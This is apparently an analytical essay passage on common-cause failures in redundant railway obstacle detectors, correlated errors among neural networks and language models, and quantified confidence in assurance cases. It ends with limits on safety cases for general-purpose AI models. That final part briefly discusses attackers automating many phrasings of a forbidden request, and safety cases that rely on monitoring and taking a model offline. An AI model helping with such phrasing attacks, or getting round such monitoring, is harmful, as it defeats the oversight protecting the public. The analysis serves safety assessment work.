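Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a system hazard rate about 300 times lower than the maximum allowed, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. The calculation leaves out the final voter. If the voter wrongly reported a clear track once in 100 million demands, it would add 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than twice the calculated total. The rate they give for one module, 6 × 10⁻⁵, also does not match their own inputs, but this error does not affect the final figure.

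### What the freight calculation assumes about independence

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Hardware faults in a module's two channels are independent, because the channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring.
- When fog, snow or a sandstorm spoils both images, at least one channel notices and has the train stopped.
- The two channels of a module misjudge obstacles independently.
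- The three modules also misjudge obstacles independently, because their developers train the networks differently and use different image-processing software.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test only for the third. They would use an existing method to find the pixels each channel's answer depends on, then check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If the sets are independent, the researchers conclude that the channels' misses are too.

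That conclusion does not follow, since two channels can rely on different parts of an image and still both miss an obstacle because it is small and dark. The test may also reject good pairs, because two channels that correctly recognise a fallen tree should both rely on the part of the image that shows it. A more direct test would record which obstacles each channel misses and count those that both miss.

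The assumption about the modules also matters more than the one that the test addresses. Suppose that a fifth of each channel's misses are shared with the other channel in its module, but that the modules remain independent. The hazard rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still acceptable. Now suppose instead that 5% of each channel's misses are shared by all six. The rate is then at least

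1/12 per hour × 0.04 × 0.05 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one overlooked obstacle in 6,000 hours. This is about 1,700 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, all six channels could share no more than about one miss in 33,000.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Engineers call a single cause that defeats several channels a common cause. They often describe its effect with a beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that it has in common with the others. If two channels each fail with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

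β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*².

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidental ones. The results below are for two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000.

| Share of misses in common | Both channels miss | Increase over independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 times |

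*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives typical beta factors for hardware of 0.01 to 0.3. Within that range, shared failures account for nearly all of the probability that both channels fail. Reducing each channel's failure probability tenfold therefore reduces the pair's only about tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same common cause of failure gives almost no further reduction.

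Two detectors can miss the same obstacles even if their developers never communicate, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. In a hypothetical example, 1% of obstacles are hard, each detector misses a tenth of these, and neither misses an easy one. Each detector then misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall. Even if their errors on any given hard obstacle are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

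### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already using pairs of such programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

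Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the answers against those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their model of independent failures predicts about 126. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the deviation was far larger than that level requires.

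Individual pairs varied widely around the average. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a second program, from the other university, also failed on all of them. A system that ran both and needed only one right answer would have failed as often as the better program alone. Many other pairs shared no failures in the million tests.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one possible arrangement. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

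Knight and Leveson cautioned against generalizing their result, which came from one small application. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made errors that others had made. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. A system with several versions may be more reliable than any one of them, but less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

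### Errors that learned models share

Separately trained models often learn from the same data, which is another reason they may fail together. To find out how much this matters, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and the photographs in CIFAR-10. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, structure and method of setting the initial weights.

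When all three were the same, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. When all three differed, it fell to 0.58 and 0.65, almost entirely because the networks used separate data. With a correlation of 0.58, two letter networks that are each wrong about 10% of the time are both wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

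The two networks were most likely to share the errors they made with high certainty, which gave the least warning. The correlation between their errors was close to 1 for the letters about which both were most certain and about 0.27 for those about which they were least certain. Some of the errors in the first group may be due to wrong labels, which would make both networks appear to fail. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

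Full object detectors behave similarly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors with different designs on images from a driving simulator, counting missed objects, wrong labels and false detections as errors. The last column shows the figures expected if every detector erred as often as the first and their errors were independent.

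| Number of detectors | Objects on which all err | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.03% |

The extra detectors help, but the fifth reduces the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. All five fail together about 160 times as often as multiplying their individual error rates would predict. The measured figures are also a best case, because they assume a voting rule that picks the right answer whenever at least one detector has it.

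Detectors with different designs shared fewer errors than versions of the same design. Two detectors from the YOLO family, which have much of their structure in common, erred on the same objects about 15% of the time. For FCOS and SSD, whose designs are less similar, the figure was only 7%, although SSD was the weakest of the five detectors on its own. Using five cameras with one detector reduced shared errors to 9.7%, a smaller improvement than using five detectors with one camera. Nagao and Machida placed the cameras at most 1.2 m apart, so the cameras probably had similar views of most objects.

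Language models also share errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Errors were more alike when two models came from the same company or were both accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

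Voting among models is a weak remedy for model errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

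None of these figures is a beta factor for a railway camera. The error rates are much higher than 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows whether rarer errors would be equally correlated. But the evidence consistently shows correlated errors, and it gives engineers no reason to assume independence by default.

### When a second protection makes matters worse

The usual common-cause calculation assumes that adding a channel never increases the chance of a miss. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception in simulations of a driverless train in a shunting yard. A neural network checked video frames of the track for signals, and two conventional protections supervised the train.

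The safety shield used a map of the signals to ignore detections where no signal stood, and it stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The certificate checker examined the part of the image that supposedly contained a signal and rejected the detection if it could not confirm the expected features. The team ran 500 simulations of each combination.

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections | Average distance travelled |
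|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 6.4 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 0 | 221.2 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 20,611 | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 0 | 216.8 |

The unprotected train was safe only because it stopped almost immediately, at the first stop signal that the network falsely detected. The checker removed every false detection, whereas the shield left them in place but did not act on them. With the shield alone, 17% of runs still led to a dangerous situation, and adding the checker raised this to 37%. Multiplying the two protections' failure rates, as if they were independent, would have given about 6%.

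The checker caused the extra danger by rejecting correct detections. For example, the network could correctly recognise a signal to proceed, and the signal could then change to stop. The shield no longer applied by then, so if the checker rejected the network's detection of the stop signal, the train could drive past it. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signals from checking, 80.4% of the runs with both protections were safe, close to the result for the shield alone.

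The simulation was simple and the network made many errors, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real railway. But the mechanism could occur in any system where one protection can cancel another's correct output. The freight design avoids it by letting any channel stop the train. A false alarm in any of the six channels therefore also stops the train, and Gleirscher and colleagues do not estimate how often this would happen.

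### A bound without independence

Bishop and Povyakalo developed a method for systems whose parts are not all available for testing together, as happened with the computerised protection systems at the Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C nuclear power stations. It uses tests of the separate parts to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, without assuming that the parts fail independently.

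Suppose two parallel channels contain the same fault, which a random demand triggers with probability *q*. A test of either channel can reveal the fault, so if one channel passes *n*₁ tests and the other passes *n*₂, on separately chosen demands, *q* is at most about 3/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) at 95% confidence. Bishop and Povyakalo prove that no other pattern of shared faults allows a higher failure probability.

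For a more complicated system, the engineer lists the smallest combinations of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, then adds up the tests for the components in each combination. The bound is 3/*N*min, where *N*min is the lowest of these totals. The following examples use 3,000 failure-free tests in all.

| Arrangement | Tests per component | *N*min | Bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
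| Two parallel channels | 1,500 each | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| Majority of three different programs | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 0.0015 |
| Majority of three different programs | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 0.015 |
| Majority of three identical copies | Any split | 3,000 | 0.0010 |

After 1,500 tests of each parallel channel, each has a bound of 0.002. Multiplying these bounds would give 4 × 10⁻⁶, but the table's bound for the pair is 0.001, which is 250 times higher. Testing the complete system 3,000 times would give the same bound, so dividing it into channels saves no testing. Three identical copies get a better bound than three different programs because a test of any copy is also a test of the others, but the copies are not necessarily safer.

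How tests are distributed among components can matter a lot in irregular systems. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a five-component example in which a good plan for 20,000 tests, which gives one component none, lowers the bound by about a sixth compared with a simpler plan.

As with any such bound, the test demands must be representative and independent, and testers must notice every failure. Engineers must also calculate the contribution of hardware faults separately. Most importantly, no component may fail a test. That condition suits reactor protection software, which engineers correct and retest from the beginning if it fails, but not a camera channel that misses 4% of obstacles.

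The freight railway would therefore have to test the six channels together. To show at 95% confidence that they meet its tolerable rate, it would need 2.5 million independent demands with none missed by all six. If each train met two demands a day, 1,000 trains would take nearly three and a half years to collect them.

### When multiplication is sound

Multiplying probabilities requires no assumption of independence if each probability is conditional on the ones before it. The earlier calculation for the passenger train met this condition by using the share of the camera's misses that the laser scanner catches. A scanner that detects 99.9% of all obstacles may catch only half of those the camera misses, in which case the correct figure to use is 50%.

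To measure what share of the camera's misses the scanner also misses, a team has to run both on the same obstacles. If the scanner detects all 59 obstacles in an independently collected sample of camera misses, the team can say with 95% confidence that the scanner shares no more than 5% of the camera's misses. If the camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, the team would need about 59,000 obstacles to collect that sample. Testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 obstacles, so measuring the dependence takes about as much data as measuring the joint miss rate. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly conclude that, for full independence, proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system without redundancy.

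Developers can find camera misses faster by staging difficult obstacles, provided they weight the results by how often each kind occurs. They could also calculate a joint miss rate for each kind of weather and light, which would remove the dependence that comes from those conditions, but they would still have to check for dependence within each condition. When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped images by how uncertain the networks were, the errors within the groups were still not independent.

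Some design evidence makes a low beta factor more believable. Separate power supplies and wiring are good grounds for treating random electrical faults as nearly independent. Gleirscher and colleagues report that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. In the experiments with letters and photographs, separate training data were a better sign of different errors than separate network designs, but different designs clearly helped in the driving simulator. Radar or a laser scanner should fail for different reasons from a camera, but dense fog or an obstacle close to the ground could still make several sensors fail at once. A team that later retrains both channels on the same new images should measure the overlap between their errors again.

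An assessor may also be unsure whether the channels are independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, treat this as a belief to which the assessor assigns a probability. Suppose both miss rates are known to be 1 in 1,000, and an assessor is 99% sure that the channels do no worse than independence. In the worst case they share every miss if that belief is wrong, and the joint miss rate is

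0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 91,000. To claim 1 in 500,000, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure, and no published measurement of learned detectors described here would justify that.

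## Whether a confidence score for an argument is a probability of anything

An assessor may have to say how likely it is that two channels fail independently, or that a detector's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. The assessor could name a figure directly, but researchers have tried to derive such figures from the assurance argument. The assessor scores each piece of evidence from 0 to 1, and a set of formulas uses these scores to calculate a score for the top claim. If that final score were the probability that the claim is true, it could serve as the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference.

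### From the evidence to the top claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example with invented scores. The claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, and the subclaim is that testing exercised the program to a specified level. The assessor is 80% confident in the subclaim, 90% confident in the conditions under which the step is valid, and 95% confident in the inference from the subclaim to the claim. Confidence in the claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68, which becomes an input to the next step up in the argument.

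Most claims have several subclaims, so the assessor also needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose tests, scored 0.5, and a formal verification, scored 0.75, support the claim that a system is fit for use. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, treat these as alternatives, either of which could support the claim alone. They multiply the doubts (one minus each score), so confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875. If the claim needed both, multiplying the scores would give 0.375.

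A Bayesian network can represent subclaims that depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby use one for the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The test oracle is the reference for judging whether each output is right, such as the labels on the test images for a trained detector.

| Judgement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The program is correct, if the specification is correct / incorrect | 99% / 50% |
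| The oracle is correct, if the specification is correct / incorrect | 95% / 2% |
| A correct program passes, with a correct / faulty oracle | 100% / 50% |
| An incorrect program passes, with a correct / faulty oracle | 5% / 30% |

Before testing, the program is correct with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 98.5%. If the specification is correct, a correct program passes with probability 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. The same calculation for the other cases gives

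correct and passes: 0.9801 × 0.975 + 0.005 × 0.51 ≈ 0.958,

incorrect and passes: 0.0099 × 0.0625 + 0.005 × 0.295 ≈ 0.0021.

After the program passes testing, confidence that it is correct is 0.958 ÷ (0.958 + 0.0021), or 99.8%. About 70% of the remaining doubt comes from the 1% chance that the specification is wrong, because a wrong specification tends to cause errors in both the program and the oracle. Multiplying separate scores would leave out this dependence.

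Bloomfield and Rushby then add a judgement about whether the specification is testable. They report that an incorrect program would pass 33% of the time, or 13% if the team tests only against specifications that it considers testable. The inputs they print give 14% and 8%. Their reported results would follow if one input were about 86% instead of the 30% in the table. They say that the inputs are invented, so the error does not affect the method, but 33% is as believable as 14%, so a reader could not detect the error from the output.

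### Recording ignorance separately

A single probability cannot distinguish an assessor with strong evidence on both sides from one with no evidence, since both might answer 0.5. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. In Guiochet and colleagues' example of an indicator light, the assessor assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and the remaining 0.3 to "either".

Subjective logic, the basis of the traffic-cone detector's three figures, calls these quantities belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An analyst can calculate them from *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it:

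belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The formula treats small and large samples differently even if the success rate is the same.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 900 successes in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (May 2026), Herd, Kelly and colleagues specified how these triples should pass through every part of an argument. Each link between two claims has two opinions about the upper claim, one for when the lower claim is true and one for when it is false. Assessors therefore have to justify the inference as well as the evidence. The analyst can either state an assumption as a condition of the claim ("the detector is safe if the test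 images resemble the line") or include doubt about it in the result.

Their worked example has three pieces of evidence, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. A team can learn more from these three values than from a single number, because high uncertainty suggests collecting more evidence, while high disbelief suggests that something is wrong with the system. But an assessor who needs a prior has to decide how to allocate the 0.21. Counting all of it against the claim gives 0.74, counting all of it in favour gives 0.95, and the usual default of splitting it equally gives 0.845.

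The links lower the score even when all three pieces of evidence are certain. In the example, belief then falls to 0.95 after one link, 0.91 after two and 0.86 at the top. Herd and colleagues gave every link a belief of 0.95 for illustration, so the missing 0.14 depends on that value and the number of links, not on the system.

### Twenty subclaims at 0.99

How an author divides an argument can change the score substantially. Suppose the top claim needs twenty independent subclaims, each with a score of 0.99. Multiplying the scores gives 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. If the author splits each subclaim into two and the assessor gives each half 0.99, the result is 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, although no evidence has changed.

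The multiplication is valid. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim and splits it into two equally doubtful independent halves should be about 99.5% sure of each half. The 0.67 appears because the assessor gave 0.99 both to a claim and to each of its halves, which is inconsistent. But people seldom distinguish 99% from 99.5% when they judge a test report, and some of the published techniques use only a five-point scale. In practice, the score therefore depends partly on how finely the author divided the argument.

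Multiplying the confidence scores for individual safety concerns penalises thoroughness. A developer who addresses the nine concerns on Willers and colleagues' list, with a confidence of 0.99 in each, gets an overall score of 0.91. Addressing the fourteen on the later list, at the same confidence, lowers the score to 0.87.

Splitting evidence can also raise a score. Under the rule for alternatives, a single test report scored at 0.9 gives a result of 0.9. If the author splits it into two reports, and the assessor scores each at 0.9 and treats them as independent, the result is 0.99.

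Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven rules for a claim with three subclaims scored 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Relation between the subclaims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Add the doubts | The claim needs all three, and their dependence is unknown | 0.55 |
| Multiply the scores | The claim needs all three, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| Multiply conditional scores | Each builds on the one before | 0.76 |
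| Average | They cover separate, equally important parts | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate parts with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.865 |
| Take the highest | One covers everything that the others cover | 0.90 |
| Multiply the doubts | Each independently removes some of the same concerns | 0.997 |

The third row uses 0.89 and 0.95 for the later subclaims because confidence in them rises once the earlier ones hold. Doubt about the top claim ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. Each rule is reasonable for the relation it describes, but someone has to judge which relation holds. For two subclaims at 49%, the score is 49% if they remove exactly the same concerns, 98% if they remove entirely different ones and 74% if they are independent.

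### What Graydon and Holloway found

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA engineers at Langley, examined whether anyone had shown that such scores are trustworthy. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) collects twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or close relatives, and one uses weighted averages. A journal version followed in 2017.

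For each technique, they recorded its inventors' claims and evidence. They then tried to reproduce the inventors' example and to find a similar argument for which the technique gives an implausible score. Where possible, they kept the original structure, rules and weights to make it harder to object that they had misapplied the technique. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques.

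Graydon and Holloway considered the lack of validation at least as serious. They list an empirical assessment for only two of the twelve techniques. Inventors usually presented one worked example with a plausible result, which cannot show that a technique will work on other arguments. Guiochet and colleagues, who proposed one of the twelve, ran simulations and then designed their own rule for subclaims that a claim needs together. They designed it to show the trends they considered right, which is sensible, but it means that plausible output is not evidence for the rule.

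A technique that fails on one counterexample might still do better on average than expert judgement alone. Graydon and Holloway reply that only controlled experiments or historical studies could establish this, and that the burden of proof lies with the technique's inventors. They conclude that the techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service. They also repeat other researchers' warning that the appearance of rigour may lead people to trust "superficially plausible nonsense".

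Herd and colleagues' 2026 method does not meet this demand. It makes the calculation for every link explicit, which leaves less freedom to choose a convenient rule, but Herd and colleagues use illustrative numbers and report no comparison with outcomes. They also acknowledge that several of the operations assume independent evidence, and that this assumption often fails when metrics share a data set or model. The requirements for the train's track detector have this problem, because one carelessly labelled data set could distort the results for fog, glare and dirty lenses alike.

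### Logic before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing assurance cases, assessors calculate a confidence score only after they are satisfied with the argument's logic. They first check that the argument is logically sound, so that the claim must be true if the subclaims and stated conditions are. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong. The developers have to refute each defeater or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk. The aim is a case that no credible new information would overturn.

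The score then has a modest role. A team can use it to find the weakest branch of the argument, or to help decide how much evidence to omit for a less critical item, such as aircraft software at one of the lower levels. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on an earlier form of the method, assessors do not use probabilistic doubt for overall decisions.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend numbers partly because words can mislead too. They cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, when people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

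They have abandoned two of their earlier rules for general use. Both rules, multiplying scores and adding doubts, produced very low confidence at the top of any large argument, almost regardless of its content. Their new method chooses a rule for each step according to how the subclaims relate, and they say Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it.

The weighted average still gives odd results in some extreme cases. In one of their examples, hazard 1 accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 for 30% and everything else for 10%. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. If the assessor then learns that nobody has controlled the remaining hazards and sets the last figure to zero, the average falls only to 82.5%, even though the claim that every hazard is under control is certainly false. The average can be read as the share of the risk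 that the developers have probably dealt with, which is useful to know, but it isn't the probability that the claim is true.

Another example combines testing, at 95% confidence, with static analysis (automated inspection of the code), at 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The assessor is 90% sure that the two methods are sufficiently independent, and multiplying by this gives 89.6%. An assessor who used only the testing would report 95%. The combined figure is lower because the rule assigns zero confidence to the case where the methods are dependent, even though the testing would still count for something. Using 95% in that case would give an overall figure of about 99%.

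Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that an argument with an uncontrolled hazard would fail the logical check, so nobody would calculate a score for it. This is a good defence of Assurance 2.0 as a way of reaching decisions, but it relies on the assessors, rather than the formula, to reject bad arguments. The score then describes only arguments the assessors have accepted, and its reliability depends on how often they accept a bad one.

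### A detector with two certain claims and an uncertain goal

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows how a score can be wrong even when every input is right. In its example, a network draws boxes around pedestrians, and some of the boxes are too small. Added software therefore makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as tall, the largest corrections that the illustrative training images required. The goal is for the enlarged boxes always to cover the pedestrian in the operating domain.

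The first version of the argument rests on the claims that the training data faithfully represent the operating domain and that the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes in those data. An assessor who is 100% sure of both claims would calculate 100% confidence in the goal.

When Cheng and colleagues translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software, the goal did not follow from the premises. Nothing in the argument established that the labels enclosed the pedestrians. If a labeller had left people's feet outside the label, the enlarged box could cover the label and still miss part of the person. The proof succeeded only after Cheng and colleagues added the claim that the labels enclose the pedestrians, and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

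They conclude that a computed score is valid only if the lower claims logically imply the goal, and that otherwise it is at most an upper bound. For example, if an argument scores 100% but omits a claim it needs to imply the goal, adding that claim at 90% confidence would reduce the score to 90%. The goal might still be true by luck, so the score is an upper bound on the support the argument gives the goal, not on the goal's probability. If the lower claims do imply the goal, the goal is at least as probable as all of them being true together. Doubt about the goal is then at most the sum of the doubts about the lower claims, whether or not those claims are independent.

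Making an argument sound can require an unrealistic assumption. To make the proof work, Cheng and colleagues interpreted "faithfully represent" to mean that whatever holds for every training image also holds for every image in operation. They call this condition extremely strong and use it for simplicity. No real data set would satisfy it, so an honest assessor would give that claim a score near zero. A more believable version would allow for some failures, and the goal would then have to state how many.

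### Hours of work

Practitioners have been slow to adopt these methods. In a 2025 study, Simon Diemert, Jens Weber and a colleague interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases and found that the extra effort was a key barrier. Herd and colleagues, citing recent research on practice, add that practitioners lack adequate guidance on how to produce and interpret the numbers.

Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how much effort quantitative confidence assessment takes in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, a workshop preprint from June. They model an argument as a regular tree of about 350 nodes, close to the average of 370 in six published cases, and count the decisions an assessor would have to make with each of three methods. Their own method, Certus, lets assessors describe their beliefs in words, from "reject" to "certain", and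 write rules for combining those beliefs.

| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 735 | 26 | 34 |

Diemert and Weber assume that an assessor takes five minutes for each decision about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. They say they chose these times by intuition, and they did not time any assessors. For the average case, they also assume that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

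The results depend largely on the five minutes allowed for each judgement. At that rate, judging the model's 132 pieces of evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours for Certus and 11 of the 14 for the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because it needs two judgements about each piece, which the model counts as ten minutes. If an assessor could make both in five, the total would be about 15 hours. The one-hour difference between Certus and the Bayesian network is too small to mean much. The paper also discloses that Diemert works for a company that sells assurance-case tools.

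Even 26 hours would be a small part of the work on a driverless train. But five minutes is very little time to judge whether a set of test images is representative of a railway line, and a hurried score for that evidence would undermine every claim above it in the argument.

### When a score could serve as a prior

A confidence score combines an assessor's beliefs about the evidence and the inferences, and it depends on how the argument is divided and which rules combine the beliefs. It equals the probability of the top claim only if the beliefs are consistent with each other and the rules match how the claims depend on one another. Even then, the score need not reflect how often a component fails, since the two hypothetical detectors with identical files would receive identical scores despite their different miss rates.

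Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors can combine subjective confidence with failure-free testing to obtain worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. When the claim is that a program is correct, the score plays the part of *q*, the probability that the software is fault-free. For an image classifier, the claim must instead concern the failure rate. For a score to serve as prior belief in a failure bound, these conditions seem necessary:

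- The top claim states the bound, for example that the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 100,000 on this line.
- The lower claims logically imply it.
- The rules do not assume independence that nobody has shown.
- The argument leaves out the test results that will later update the prior, since they would otherwise count twice.
- Similar scores have proved about right in the past.

The rule for combining doubts can alone decide the outcome. Suppose the three subclaims scored 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 supported a bound of 10⁻⁵, and the detector then handled 10,000 representative demands without a miss. Adding the doubts gives a prior confidence of 55% in that bound, and the assessor is then 75% confident in a bound of 10⁻⁴ after the test. Multiplying the doubts gives a prior of 99.7% and a final confidence of 99.9%.

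The stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, because its top claim is a miss rate and it combines its factors with a formula. However, its 99.99% is statistical confidence and cannot serve as a prior. No study described here provides the track record that the last condition requires.

Without that record, the cautious approach is to add the doubts about each premise. An argument with twenty premises could then justify the 90% prior in the earlier detector example only if the doubts averaged at most 0.5% per premise, or 10% in total. If an assessor is 90% sure that the test images resemble the line, the doubt about that premise alone is 10%.

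## Whether the methods carry over to general-purpose AI models

Developers have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose AI models too, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. But the calculations that work for a train's obstacle detector rely on facts that have no counterpart for these models. The detector has one job on one railway, while a general-purpose model takes almost any request from almost anyone.

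The stop-sign calculation needed an upper limit on how often the car would leave its operating domain. A general-purpose model has no defined operating domain, because customers connect it to new tools and give it jobs that its developer never tried. It also has no stable operational profile. The developer can count last month's requests, but the mix changes whenever a new product becomes popular. Without a defined domain and a stable profile, nobody can draw the representative test sample that every bound based on counting failures requires.

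Some users also look for failures on purpose. Schnitzer and colleagues could leave deliberate attacks out of the train study, but such attacks are a main concern for a general-purpose model. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 100,000 phrasings of a forbidden request. At the same average failure rate, someone who tries one phrasing will almost certainly fail, but someone whose program tries 100,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. That person can then reuse the phrasing and share it.

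Some of the harms that most worry developers have never happened, so there are no events to count. A period without events still gives an upper limit on how often they happen, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out for biological weapons attacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but the limit is loose. Twenty years without a certain kind of attack would support an upper limit of 3/20, or 15% a year, at 95% confidence. That limit would describe years in which attackers had no general-purpose AI model to help them.

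### A cyber safety case with illustrative scores

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assess how much confidence a safety case for an advanced general-purpose model deserves. They used a published template for an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Other arguments accept that the model has the ability but claim that controls would stop it or that it can be trusted not to cause harm. The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of novel attacks.

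Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the template into a claim that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. They assessed it with Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, and gave each element an illustrative score.

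| Claim | Score given the evidence | Score for the supporting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The model goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The three steps follow each other without delay | | 0.8 |

Multiplying the seven scores gives 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so adding doubts gives a minimum confidence of zero. For 95% confidence in this fragment, each element would need a score of about 99.3%, and the full case contains many more elements.

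The scores are invented, so the 0.17 is not evidence about any model. The 99.3% is more informative, because some elements could hardly reach it. The third row, for example, is a forecast that executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day, and there are too few similar decisions to estimate well how often they would.

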